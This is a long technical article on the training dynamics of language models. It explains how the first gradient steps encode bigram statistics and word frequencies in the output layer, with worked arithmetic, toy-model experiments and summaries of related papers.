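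*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) derives this end point in general for a trained output matrix with fixed context vectors. For any two tokens that occur after a given context, gradient descent brings the difference between their logits to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For tokens that never occur after it, whose ideal logit is minus infinity, the weights grow without bound in a direction that lowers those logits without changing the differences among the others. The context vectors must make it possible to satisfy both conditions, as orthonormal embeddings do. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) derives the same log-ratio rule for models whose width is at least V, as the penalty on large weights goes to zero.

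The four-token language makes the first step look more accurate than it generally is, because whenever a token has two possible successors, they are equally likely. If "cat" instead followed "the" three times out of four and "dog" once, their ideal logits would differ by log 3, about 1.1. After one step with η = 12 they would differ by 2, making "cat" more than seven times as likely as "dog" instead of three times. With η = 24, "cat" would be 55 times as likely. The logit of "dog" after "the" would not move, because its probability of 1/4 is what a uniform guess over four tokens gives. The first step ranks the successors correctly, but the ratios between their probabilities depend on the learning rate.

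With realistic frequencies, the two tables differ much more. Suppose "Barack" makes up one token in 100,000 and "Obama" follows it nine times out of ten. This pair's entry in B is about 0.000009. A word that follows " the" only one time in a thousand has an entry of about 0.000034, nearly four times as large. A single step therefore encodes a minor successor of " the" more strongly than one of the most predictable pairs in the language. In a converged bigram model, "Obama" would have by far the highest logit after "Barack".

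Yao and Xu trained models with the design of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, on separate subsets of the Pile. Across the subsets, pairs of tokens with more similar distributions of preceding tokens tended to have more similar unembedding vectors. This correlation supports the idea that predecessors shape the unembedding vectors, but it can't be used to distinguish the first step from the end point, because both formulas give two tokens with the same predecessors in the same proportions vectors that point in the same or nearly the same direction.

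Their arithmetic experiments give better evidence about the cause. The task was to add two numbers from 11 to 20 to a starting number from 101 to 140. In one version the answer wrapped around, so that 101 came after 140. A linear model, which adds up the three embeddings and applies the output layer, could not learn this version properly. Its unembedding vectors still formed a ring, with 140 next to 101, so the ring cannot have come from solving the task. The update formula predicts the ring because neighbouring answers occur with largely the same starting numbers, so the gradient pulls their vectors towards largely the same embeddings.

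### Embeddings that are only nearly orthogonal

The four-token example needed embeddings at right angles. Real embeddings start as random vectors, which are almost at right angles to each other in a space with many dimensions. Suppose each of a vector's d entries is random with mean zero and variance 1/d, so that its squared length is close to 1. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each with a typical size of 1/d and equally likely to be positive or negative. Most of the terms cancel, leaving a sum with a typical size of √d × 1/d = 1/√d. For d = 768 that is 0.036, or an angle within about two degrees of a right angle. GPT-2's vocabulary has more than a billion pairs of tokens, and a few of these pairs will have dot products as large as 0.2.

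*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to describe weight matrices as associative memories. A matrix can store many pairs of vectors as a sum with one term per pair. Multiplying the matrix by one of the input vectors returns mainly that vector's partner, because the input has almost no overlap with the other inputs. After the first step, the output layer is a memory of this kind that stores a row of B for each embedding.

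The small overlaps still do something. For embeddings of length 1, the logit of b after a is

η B_ab + η Σ B_a'b (e_a' · e_a)

where the sum runs over all the other predecessors a'. The first term is the entry that the step was supposed to write, and the rest is crosstalk from the other rows. For a common token the crosstalk is minor. For a rare token it can be larger than the signal, since the signal is proportional to the token's own small frequency while the crosstalk comes mostly from the very common tokens.

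In the "Barack" example, the signal for "Obama" was 0.000009 (leaving out η). A word that follows " the" one time in a hundred has an entry of 0.00034 in the row of " the". If the embeddings of " the" and "Barack" overlap by 0.036, this adds 0.000012 to that word's logit after "Barack", which is more than the signal for "Obama". The same overlap multiplies the entire row, so a positive overlap slightly raises the logits of the words that tend to follow " the", and a negative overlap lowers them. Each of the other common tokens adds its own row in the same way.

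Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, calculate how much survives this crosstalk. In their task, every input has one right output, as a country has one capital, and the frequency of the i-th most common pair is proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1. They train a matrix between two fixed sets of random vectors, whereas here the unembedding vectors themselves move, but the crosstalk from overlapping inputs is the same size in both cases. They count a pair as learned when the right output has the highest logit. After one step of gradient descent, only about the d^(1/(2α)) most common pairs are learned, up to logarithmic factors. Rarer pairs have a signal below roughly 1/√d, and crosstalk from the few most common pairs overwhelms it. For a width of d = 768, this is roughly 28 pairs if α is close to 1, and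 9 if α is 1.5. In simulations with 100,000 pairs, the number learned grew with the width at about the predicted rate.

The formula for the first step gives the vectors exactly, but a rare token's successors cannot yet be read back out of them. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) credits Cabannes and colleagues with showing that uneven frequencies and correlated embeddings together cause this interference during gradient descent. Much of the interference is temporary, because once the predictions after " the" are roughly right, that row stops producing large updates and the rarer rows supply a growing share of the gradient. It cannot disappear entirely in a real model, because only d vectors can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, and V is much larger than d.

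## Why do tokens that follow common words move in a shared direction?

Tokens that follow the same common word move in a shared direction because the first training step adds that word's embedding to all of their unembedding vectors. Apart from the small centring term, the update for token b weights the embedding of each predecessor a by P(a)P(b|a). As the "Barack" example showed, a rare predecessor therefore contributes little compared with " the", even if b reliably follows it.

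The direction of b's update depends on how b's occurrences divide among its predecessors, since P(a)P(b|a) equals P(b)P(a|b). "Obama" mostly comes after words like "President" and "Barack", so its update points mainly towards their embeddings rather than that of " the". But a large part of English text consists of words that come right after an article, a preposition, "to" or a punctuation mark, and there are only a few dozen such predecessors.

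### The overlap of two tokens' predecessors

The dot product of two updates measures how far they point the same way. If the embeddings are orthonormal, it is

(change in u_b) · (change in u_c) = η² Σ_a B_ab B_ac

The sum on the right is the entry for b and c in the matrix BᵀB, where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. Without the centring term, Im and colleagues write this entry as

P(b)P(c) Σ_a P(a|b)P(a|c)

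Only predecessors that b and c share contribute to it. Im and colleagues call BᵀB the interchangeability mapping, because words with the same predecessors can often replace each other in a sentence.

Suppose two nouns are equally frequent and each follows "the" 30% of the time. The other 70% of each noun's occurrences come after 70 different words, at 1% each, and the two nouns share none of these words. The overlap between the two nouns is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the overlap of each noun with itself is 0.09 + 70 × 0.01² = 0.097. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is 0.09/0.097, or about 0.93, so the angle is about 22 degrees.

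So the two nouns get nearly the same update even though they have different predecessors 70% of the time. This is because the overlap uses squared shares. "The" is 30 times as common before each noun as any other predecessor, so it counts 900 times as much. The cosine stays high until the share of "the" is quite small:

| Share of each noun's occurrences that follow "the" (the rest at 1% per word, none shared) | Cosine of the two updates |
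|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.21 |

The result also depends on how thinly the other occurrences are spread. If the remaining 70% came after only seven words, at 10% each, the cosine would be 0.56 instead of 0.93. The nouns' frequencies affect only the lengths of their updates. Embeddings that are only approximately at right angles give nearly the same result. With random embeddings of width 768, the small overlaps would typically change the 0.93 by less than 0.01.

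### Why grammatical classes cluster early

The most common predecessors are mostly function words and punctuation, and grammar largely determines what can follow them. Nouns and adjectives come after "the", verbs after "to", and sentence openers after a full stop. Each predecessor therefore gives many tokens a shared direction, and tokens of the same class tend to get the same mixture of directions.

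Tokens from different classes get almost unrelated updates, even if they share some predecessors. Suppose a noun follows "the" 30% of the time, a verb follows "to" 30% of the time, and both follow a comma 5% of the time. If each of their other predecessors accounts for 1% and none are shared, the cosine similarity between their updates is about 0.03.

Im and colleagues computed BᵀB from the word counts of TinyStories. Among the words with the highest entries for "happy" are "sad", "excited", "scared", "proud" and "angry". For "wanted" they include "saw", "had", "asked" and "went". The words are grouped by grammatical role more than by meaning, since "happy" and "sad" are opposites that fit into the same sentences. The grouping is also rather coarse. "Little" and "big" are among the top successors of "the" in the same corpus, along with "park" and "dog", so the pull towards e_the does not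 separate adjectives from nouns. Other predecessors, such as "very", have to do that.

Each entry of BᵀB contains the factor P(b)P(c), so the entries are not cosines. A frequent word can therefore have a higher entry with b than b has with itself. The list for "they" has "she" first, ahead of "they", which would be impossible for cosines if the list runs from strongest to weakest.

These overlaps also affect the rest of the network. From the second step on, the layers push the hidden state towards the unembedding vectors of the correct next tokens. A push along u_b raises the logit of every other token c in proportion to u_b · u_c, which at this point is roughly an entry of BᵀB. So if a layer learns to raise the logit of "park" in some context, it also raises the logits of "car" and "dog" there.

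### Which tokens move the other way

Tokens with P(b|the) below 1/V move away from e_the. This group includes nearly all verb forms, such as " went", and fragments that occur only inside words.

Some nouns also move away from e_the, even though "the" is the token that most often precedes them. A noun that has "the" before it in 30% of its occurrences still moves away from e_the if it makes up fewer than about one in 450,000 tokens, because it is too rare for P(b|the) to reach 1/V. These nouns reverse direction later, once the model has learned to give rare tokens a probability well below 1/V.

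The push away from e_the hardly matters for a common token. The token " of" almost never follows " the", but the pull towards its actual predecessors is thousands of times larger than the push. In the FineWeb data used for the frequencies given earlier, 270 of GPT-2's tokens never occur, so the push is their whole update. All of them get exactly the same update, −η/V times the average embedding, so they also move in a shared direction.

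Several papers have studied this push later in training. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) splits the gradient for a rare token's vector into a pull towards the hidden states where that token is correct, a push away from those where another rare token is correct, and a push away from those where a more common token is correct. It switched off parts of the gradient during training and found that the last of these causes much of the crowding of token vectors into a small region. *Stop Jostling* (2026) calls the push on incorrect tokens "marginalization" and reports that it can add significant noise to the vectors of rare tokens and of tokens from languages with little training text.

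*To See the Unseen* (2026) considers tokens that are never the correct answer. Once a network fits its data well enough, each step of gradient descent with a penalty on large weights brings the unembedding vectors of these tokens closer together. The paper gives this as one reason transformers struggle to copy unfamiliar symbols in reasoning tasks, because a model cannot choose between two tokens with nearly identical vectors.

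### Toy models with ten digits

Dial, who trains small language models as a hobby, followed a shared direction through the first 600 training steps of a GPT-2-sized transformer. The direction ended up mostly in three of the model's 768 dimensions and came to encode the unigram distribution. Dial also trained much smaller models to find out how a single dimension could end up with this role.

These toy models have no layers and predict each digit from the one before it. In the smallest model, each digit has one input number, which starts at a random value, and one output number, which starts at zero. The logit for a possible next digit is its output number multiplied by the previous digit's input number.

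At first, Dial drew every digit independently, with 9 ten times as likely as 0, so the model could learn only the digits' frequencies. With one coordinate, the input numbers converged to a constant and the output numbers came to encode the frequencies. With two coordinates, the model used both. Dial then started the first input coordinate at 10 for every digit and left the second one random. The first coordinate encoded all the frequencies, while the output numbers of the second stayed at zero.

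The update formula explains this. If every predecessor has the same value c in some coordinate, the first step changes b's unembedding vector in that coordinate by

η Σ_a P(a)(P(b|a) − 1/V) c = ηc(P(b) − 1/V)

because P(b|a), averaged over all the predecessors, is P(b). The contributions add up to the token's overall frequency. In a coordinate where the predecessors have different signs, they mostly cancel. A large c also makes the coordinate learn faster, and once it fits the frequencies, there is almost no gradient left for the others.

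In the last two toy models, a 9 always followed a 3, and the other digits were drawn as before from 0 to 8. When both coordinates started at random values, the model again spread what it learned over both. When the first coordinate started at 10, that coordinate encoded the pattern that applied after every digit, and the second contributed more to the special case of 9 after 3.

### From " the" to nearly every position

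Dial trained the GPT-2-sized model on text from FineWeb, using the code of modded-nanogpt, a public competition to train such a model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The model had 11 layers, a width of 768 and no bias terms. As *Modded-NanoGPT Walkthrough II* (2025) describes for a mid-2025 version of the code, the output layer and the last matrix of every attention and MLP layer start at zero, so the simple formula for the first step applies.

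The explanation starts with the random embedding of " the", whose most extreme entry was −3.72, in coordinate 275. That is large but not surprising, because the most extreme of 768 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 3.3 away from zero.

Because " the" is so common, this one entry affected the average over the whole text. The mean of coordinate 275 across all positions was −0.22, one of the furthest from zero of any coordinate. Dial attributes this to " the", but " the" can account for only a little more than half of it, since 0.034 × 3.72 is about 0.125. Other tokens with negative values there must account for the rest.

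On step one, the unembedding vectors of tokens that follow " the" moved towards the embedding of " the", so their values in coordinate 275 tended to fall. About 9,000 of the 50,000 tokens fell in that coordinate and the others rose. A token's other predecessors also have values there, so the 9,000 don't exactly match the tokens that follow " the". But they included most of the frequent tokens, so although the plain average over the vocabulary rose by 0.005, the average weighted by token frequency fell by 0.0035, again one of the most extreme values among the 768 coordinates.

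The rise of 0.005 cannot come from plain gradient descent, which leaves the average unembedding vector unchanged. The code trains the output layer with Adam, which on its first step moves every entry by roughly the same amount, however small the gradient. If 9,000 entries fell and 41,000 rose by the same amount, that amount was about 0.008. A weighted average of −0.0035 then implies that the tokens whose entries fell make up roughly 70% of the text, although they are only 18% of the vocabulary.

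On step two, the MLP layers began to respond. Dial describes each of their 33,792 neurons as active on about half of all inputs and, when active, adding its own output vector to the residual stream. The gradient turns these vectors towards the unembedding vectors of the tokens that come next and away from those of the other tokens. The tokens that come next are mostly frequent ones, whose unembedding vectors now had negative values in coordinate 275, so the neurons' output vectors became slightly negative there on average.

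A slight bias in the neurons' contributions is enough to move most tokens in the same direction, because about 16,000 neurons add to the stream at any position. If their contributions were independent, the random part of the sum would grow with the square root of the number of neurons, about 126, while the bias would grow with the number itself. A bias of less than 2% of the typical contribution would then push 98% of the sums in the same direction. In Dial's run, 98% of the hidden states did move further in the negative direction in coordinate 275.

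After that, coordinate 275 was much like the toy coordinate that started at 10. It had the same sign at almost every position, so the next update to the unembedding vectors lowered the values of frequent tokens at this coordinate, regardless of what came before them. This made the neurons push further in the negative direction, and the cycle repeated. The coordinate now carried information about frequent tokens in general, rather than just the successors of " the".

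### What the direction predicts

By step 600, the loss had fallen from 10.8 to 3.6 nats. Coordinate 275 had the largest average value just before the output layer, followed by 573 and 360, and no other coordinate showed the same pattern. Coordinate 573 may have started in the same way, because " the" also had a fairly large value of about 2.4 there.

Dial then froze the output layer and searched for the hidden state that best reproduces the unigram distribution. It reached a loss of 7.73 nats, compared with 7.66 for a perfect match. This close match is not very surprising, because the search could adjust all 768 coordinates freely, and a model that has learned token frequencies should have some hidden state that produces them. The vector that the search found is more informative. About half of its magnitude was in the negative direction of coordinate 275, and about a quarter each in coordinates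 360 (also negative) and 573 (positive).

The three coordinates favour somewhat different tokens. Coordinate 360 favours capitalised tokens without a leading space, which are typical of the start of a document. Coordinate 573 favours tokens that continue a word, and coordinate 275 favours those that begin a new word in the middle of a text. The coordinates are therefore three rough versions of the unigram distribution, each for a different situation.

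Dial calls the combined direction the "uncertainty vector". A neuron that is active in ambiguous contexts can lower coordinate 275, which moves the prediction towards plain token frequencies, while a neuron that responds to a specific fact can raise that coordinate. Since the final normalisation fixes the length of the hidden state, a larger component in this direction makes the rest of the hidden state smaller.

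### Does the direction have to be a single coordinate?

The update formula explains why tokens that follow a common word move in a shared direction for any set of embeddings, but not why that movement is concentrated in one coordinate. Rotating all the embeddings would rotate the updates too and leave every logit unchanged, so the formula gives no coordinate a special role. Coordinate 275 contained less than 2% of the squared length of " the"'s embedding (3.72² out of about 768). The tokens after " the" would share a direction that uses all 768 coordinates if the formula alone determined it.

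Dial's explanation is that coordinate 275 started at an extreme value. This can explain why 275 came to dominate rather than some other coordinate, but not why any single coordinate should dominate. Normally distributed embeddings have no preferred axes, so under plain gradient descent the same feedback should strengthen the average embedding, which generally points between the axes. The toy models don't settle the question because Dial fixed one coordinate at 10 by hand. The likely cause is Adam, which rescales the step for each entry separately and so makes the coordinate axes special. Only a run with a different optimiser could confirm this.

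Other features of the setup probably strengthened the effect. If the output layer had started with small random values instead of zeros, the other layers would have started changing on the first step, in partly random directions. The model also had no output bias, an adjustable number added to each token's logit. A bias can store the token frequencies directly, and Dial expects this would reduce the pressure to store them in the hidden state. The training recipe is also unusual because people have tuned it for speed. According to Dial's *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it reaches the target loss in 2 minutes and 20 seconds on hardware where an early-2024 version took 45 minutes. All the measurements at this scale come from one run of one small model.

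There is evidence of similar directions in other models, though. *Evade the Trap of Mediocrity* (2022) argued that the unembedding vectors of frequent tokens cluster, and that some direction of the hidden state has a positive dot product with all of them. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) fed 50,000 passages to each of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and picked out the individual coordinates of the last layer that had extreme values on at least half of the passages.

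In five of the eight models, these coordinates favoured frequent tokens. Pythia-12B had 36 such coordinates out of 5,120. When Macocco and colleagues set all the other coordinates to zero, the model predicted " the" for 15,272 of the passages and used only 195 different tokens, compared with 7,504 normally. When they set just the 36 to zero, accuracy fell from 43% to 34% and the predictions became more varied. The 36 coordinates acted almost like a constant, raising the logit of " the" by about 5 even where the model correctly predicted a word like " States", so the remaining coordinates had to outweigh them.

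The other three models (OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and StableLM-12B) also had extreme coordinates, but these did not clearly favour frequent tokens, so a model can work without this arrangement.

The timing in Pythia-12B was also quite different from that in Dial's run. At step 500 the model already predicted " the", " and" and " of" too often, but it had only one extreme coordinate. It had 22 at step 3,000 and 38 at step 4,000, and only 11 of those 38 were still extreme at the end of training, so the starting values of the embeddings probably didn't determine which coordinates the model ended up using. A direction spread over many coordinates would not meet Macocco and colleagues' definition, so Pythia-12B may well have had such a unigram direction at step 500.

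## Why do word frequencies show up in the predictions before bigrams?

Word frequencies come first because the hidden states at different positions share a component, and the output layer learns along that component much faster than along any single token's embedding. The derivation so far assumed that h is just e_a, so the first step produces only the bigram matrix B. But *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* and the later studies found that predictions match the unigram distribution before the bigram one. This is compatible with the derivation if h also contains the shared component.

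### The frequency term and the bigram term

Suppose the hidden state is e_a + m, where the vector m is the same at every position and at right angles to all the embeddings. The first step is then

change in u_b = η Σ_a P(a)(P(b|a) − 1/V) e_a + η(P(b) − 1/V) m

The second part depends only on b's overall frequency, as in the toy coordinate that Dial started at 10. Taking the dot product with e_a + m gives the logit of b after a:

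η|e_a|² P(a)(P(b|a) − 1/V) + η|m|² (P(b) − 1/V)

The first of these is the bigram term and the second is the frequency term. The bigram term has a factor P(a) because only positions with current token a contribute to it, whereas every position contributes to the frequency term. In effect, m precedes every token in the corpus.

This makes a large difference for ordinary predecessors. Take a token b with P(b) = 0.001 that is ten times as likely as usual after a, so P(b|a) = 0.01. If a makes up one token in 10,000, the bigram term is about 0.000001 η|e_a|² and the frequency term is about 0.001 η|m|². The two are equal when m is about 3% as long as e_a. For more common predecessors, m has to be longer:

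| Frequency of the predecessor a | Length of m, relative to e_a, at which the two terms are equal |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3% |
| 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 32% |
| 0.034 (" the") | 59% |

If we ignore 1/V, the break-even length in the table is the square root of P(a|b), the fraction of b's occurrences that come right after a.

Even this understates the advantage of frequencies, because a prediction depends on how the logits of different tokens compare. "Obama" after "Barack" had a bigram entry of 0.000009, while the comma makes up 3.6% of all tokens and gets a frequency term of 0.036 η|m|² after every token, including "Barack". The comma therefore has the higher logit once m is longer than about 1.6% of the embedding's length.

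The same formula explains why the frequency phase ends. On later steps, the model's predictions replace 1/V, and the update along m becomes η(P(b) − the model's average probability for b). This update is zero once the average prediction matches the token frequencies. The updates along the embeddings continue, and they are fastest for the most common preceding tokens. This is consistent with the early "of the first" completions in Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 runs.

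### Where the common component comes from

The average embedding over a text is not zero, so the embeddings may seem to supply m already. Common tokens count for more in that average. If the embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the four most common tokens in FineWeb by themselves give the average a length of about 0.066, which is more than the 3% in the example.

But m has to be present in each hidden state, and this average is non-zero only because a few tokens occur so often. The embedding of a token with frequency 0.0001 has a component of at most about 0.0015 along m. With random embeddings of width 768, the component is typically larger, about 0.036, but it is as likely to be negative as positive, so it would make the common tokens less likely after roughly half of the rare tokens. A network whose layers add nothing at the start, like the one in Dial's "uncertainty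 vector" run, therefore has no real common component on step one.

Layers with random weights can give hidden states a shared direction before any training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random inputs to untrained transformers and compared the final hidden states. In a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, the average cosine between the states of unrelated inputs was 0.46. With only the MLP layers it was 0.25, and with only the attention layers it was about zero.

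Word frequencies show up first because of the non-linear function in the MLP layers. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron's input is a standard normal number, its average output is 1/√(2π), or 0.40, and its average squared output is 1/2. Because two unrelated inputs share this average output, the cosine between their activation vectors is (1/2π)/(1/2) = 1/π, about 0.32. Li and colleagues prove that a random ReLU layer gives exactly this value in expectation. With tanh, which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, the expected cosine is zero.

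Attention then amplifies the effect of the MLP layers by averaging over many positions, which cancels most of what is specific to each one and keeps what they share. In a simplified test, one ReLU layer gave an average cosine of 0.31. A second such layer raised it to 0.49, whereas averaging over the sequence raised it to 0.98.

A cosine of 0.46 means that m accounts for 46% of the hidden state's squared length, which makes m about 92% as long as the rest of the state, compared with 3% in the example. If the rest of the state were just the embedding, the frequency term would be larger than the bigram term even after " the", though the bigram term would still be about 40% as large.

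At this stage m points in a random direction unrelated to word frequencies, so an untrained model favours an arbitrary token that depends on the random seed. The first training step links m to word frequencies by encoding them in the unembedding vectors along m.

The effect is much weaker in some model designs. A small GPT-2-type model ranked its favourite token first for between 2.6% and 6.75% of random sequences. For a LLaMA-2-type model of similar size, the figure was below 0.1%, only slightly above chance. Li and colleagues treat both as examples of the same bias, but the difference probably matters here. LLaMA's MLP layers multiply each activation by a second number that is as likely to be negative as positive, so their outputs should average close to zero.

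Such models could still get a common component from attention. Before training, attention weights are nearly uniform, so an attention layer adds a transformed average of the context. These averages are similar in real text because the same few tokens recur in almost every context. The attention-only test could not show this effect because its inputs were random vectors with a mean of zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) links the crowding of hidden states to attention and found the same crowding in models trained on images and audio, so uneven word frequencies can't be the only cause.

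Training produces a common component in any case. Averaged over all positions, the push that the hidden states get from the second step on is proportional to

Σ_b (P(b) − 1/V) u_b

which points towards the vectors of frequent tokens. An MLP layer can add it to the stream almost regardless of the input, as in Dial's run. If the state already contains some m, each u_b contains a multiple (P(b) − 1/V) of it, so the sum contains m multiplied by squares, which are never negative. The push therefore makes m longer.

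Signs of this also appear outside language. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), transformers learning algorithmic tasks began with dissimilar outputs, but within about 50 steps, about 80% of output tokens matched the token that followed. The hidden states at different positions had also become nearly parallel.

The best test of this explanation is to remove the common component and check whether the early phase disappears. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, using image networks without bias terms. When trained on handwritten digits, the networks first moved towards the average of all the correct outputs, whatever the image. They no longer went through this constant phase when each kind of digit was placed in its own region of a larger image, so that different kinds didn't overlap.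 The formula for m predicts this result, but the result may not carry over to language models, because these networks minimised squared error on a handful of classes.

### The output bias

In models with an output bias, training in practice stores very little information about word frequencies in that bias if it starts at zero. This is true even though the bias seems like the natural place for them, since the first step changes token b's bias by exactly η(P(b) − 1/V).

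The frequency term explains why the model learns word frequencies mostly along m, the common component of the hidden states, rather than in the output bias. An output bias is equivalent to an extra hidden-state coordinate that is always 1, so it acts like a common component of length 1. After the final normalisation, the hidden state of a model with width 768 has a squared length of about 768. If m accounts for 46% of that, |m|² is about 350, and a step of gradient descent adds about 350 times as much frequency information along m as to the bias. The model therefore learns the frequencies before the bias can move far.

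Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, found that the output bias of their translation models hardly changed from zero throughout training. (They used Adam, for which the ratio of 350 does not hold, but with Adam too a single number competes with hundreds of coordinates.)

Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, found the same pattern in a recurrent network that carries one state vector from token to token. The average state had a length of 107, compared with 132 for a typical state, and the output layer decoded it to common tokens such as the comma, " and" and " the". When Wang added an output bias to a smaller version, the bias learned to favour the same common words, but the average state shrank by only 6%. Wang suggests that the average state may also help keep the state's length stable during normalisation.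 This suggests that the relief Dial expected from an output bias is small, at least when the bias starts at zero.

Meister and colleagues instead started the bias at log P(b). If the other logits are zero, the softmax then gives exactly the unigram distribution. On FineWeb with GPT-2's tokeniser, such a model would start at a loss of 7.66 nats instead of 10.8. Its first update would also be different:

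change in u_b = η Σ_a P(a)(P(b|a) − P(b)) (e_a + m)

The m parts now cancel, because P(b|a) averages to P(b). The remainder moves u_b towards e_a only if b follows a more often than b occurs overall. The first step would contain only the part of the bigram table that frequencies do not explain.

On five of six translation datasets, this start gave final results as good as or better than those of a zero bias or no bias. The models also translated better early in training on five of the six. When Meister and colleagues removed the bias after training, the rest of the network gave *lower* probabilities to correct words the more frequent they were, so the bias had apparently come to represent frequency in its place. They measured translation quality rather than distance to a bigram table, so whether a language model with this start would learn bigrams straight away is still untested.

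They also tried to prevent the frequency phase by penalising predictions close to the unigram distribution early in training. The resulting models were no better, and some were worse.

### Where trained models hold word frequencies

GPT-2 has no output bias, but its final normalisation step adds the same learned vector to every hidden state. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi et al., 2023) removed this vector from trained models and compared their average predictions with the unigram distribution. In the smallest GPT-2, the KL divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 and perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9. In the two largest, the divergence rose only from 0.14 to 0.17. BERT has both this vector and an output bias, and removing the output bias made little difference.

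The larger GPT-2 models still encode the frequencies in their unembedding vectors. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) used a linear regression to predict the logarithm of each token's average output probability from its unembedding vector. The fit explained 89% of the variance in both the smallest and the largest GPT-2, and 86% in a Pythia model. So the part of the network that supplies m probably changes with size, and in the larger models the layers themselves seem to supply most of it.

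Cho and colleagues also edited the vectors along the direction they had found, and could make a chosen token up to 20 times more or less likely on average. In Pythia's checkpoints, corpus frequencies could be read from the unembedding vectors very early in training, before the weights had moved noticeably towards their final values.

Individual neurons can adjust how strongly word frequencies affect a prediction. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the predictions of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters are closer to the unigram distribution when the model is uncertain. They then fixed neurons in the last MLP layer, one at a time, at their average activation and measured the effect on the loss. To see how much of the effect came from word frequency, they repeated the measurement while holding constant the part of the logits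 proportional to log frequency. The effect shrank substantially for a small group of neurons, which they call token frequency neurons. They also found such neurons in GPT-2 and a larger Pythia model.

One of them has output weights that lower the logits of common tokens and raise those of rare ones, yet when it is more active, the prediction moves closer to the unigram distribution. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing those tokens brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies.

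A later paper, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), reports that a small group of neurons with a large influence on rare tokens forms during training. Some of them raise the probability of rare tokens and others lower it. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found that about 1% of last-layer neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models have an unusually large influence on rare tokens, and they found no comparable group for common tokens. They measured how much the loss changes when a neuron is fixed at its average value, but did not run Stolfo and colleagues' separate test for the frequency direction. Some of these neurons may therefore help predict particular rare words rather than adjust predictions for word frequency in general.

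## How long do a model's weights follow the first-step formula?

In a small attention-only transformer trained at a low learning rate, the output layer's weights stayed almost exactly parallel to B for thousands of steps. It is less clear how long ordinary models follow the formula. In Pythia, the similarities between tokens inside the network match the theory early in training, then diverge from it within the first 512 steps, but that comparison leaves out the unembedding vectors.

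Both results come from Im and colleagues, who extended the calculation of B to later steps and to the weights of the attention layers.

### The theorem

In their transformer, each token enters as a one-hot vector of length V, so the width d equals V and the embeddings are exactly orthonormal. The embeddings stay fixed during training. (*Context Staircase* (2026) analyses embeddings that are trained from a small initialisation.) The output matrix is V-by-V, and its column for token b is u_b. The model has attention layers, learned relative positions and a residual stream, but no MLP layers and no normalisation. All its weights start at zero or at very small random values. Training uses plain full-batch gradient descent with a fixed learning rate.

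After s steps, the output matrix is

sηB, with an error of at most 3s²η²

The size of the error is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula is simple because each step adds nearly the same ηB, as long as the predictions stay close to uniform and the hidden state stays close to e_a. Both change slowly, and the error term accounts for these changes.

The theorem covers only a short time. For sequences of T tokens and a model with L layers, the number of steps s times the learning rate η must be at most 5/(8√T) and at most 1/(12L). With 200 tokens, three layers and a learning rate of 0.005, as in one of the experiments below, the theorem covers five steps.

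Even within those five steps, the guarantee is loose. The norm of B can't exceed the square root of the frequency of the most common token pair. If that pair makes up 1% of the text, the norm is at most 0.1, and the error allowed after five steps is at least three-quarters as large as the predicted matrix. The loss would have fallen by less than 0.001 nats by then. The true error is probably much smaller, since the proof gives a bound about 650 times tighter for exactly two steps of a one-layer model with 3,000 tokens. The theorem therefore explains why the weights should start out along B, but finding out how long they stay there requires experiments.

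### Why attention comes later

The same theorem gives the early weights of the attention layers. Each is a fixed table of corpus statistics multiplied by a factor that grows with s:

| Weights | First change | Factor after s steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | step 1 | sη |
| Value matrices (what an attention layer adds to the stream) | step 2 | about (sη)²/2 |
| Attention weights (how much each earlier position counts) | step 3 | about (sη)⁴/8 |

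The powers follow from the chain rule. The gradient of the value matrices contains the output matrix, which has a factor of kη after k steps. Multiplying by the learning rate and summing over s steps gives η²(1 + 2 + … + (s − 1)), or about (sη)²/2. The gradient of the attention weights contains both the output and value matrices, so it is of order η · η² = η³, and multiplying by the learning rate gives η⁴.

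These factors multiply again when the model computes the logits. The direct path contributes bigram predictions with a factor of sη. What an attention layer adds passes through both the value and output matrices, so its factor is (sη)³/2. Changes in where the model attends have a factor of about (sη)⁷/16. After five steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the factor for bigrams is 3,200 times the factor for what attention adds, and about 65 billion times the factor for changes in where the model attends.

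This is why the model learns bigrams before anything that requires attention. To use a trigram, it has to pick out the token just before the current one. Until the attention weights change, each attention layer averages all positions equally, so it can pass on which tokens have occurred but not their order. Consistent with this, deleting the information about positions in Hoogland and colleagues' small transformer made almost no difference before the bigram stage ended.

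The powers of sη determine the order only while sη is well below 1. In the experiments, sη reaches 16 and even 160, but the later terms presumably stay small because their tables consist of products of several frequencies. The argument also requires plain gradient descent, in which a weight with a tiny gradient changes very little at each step.

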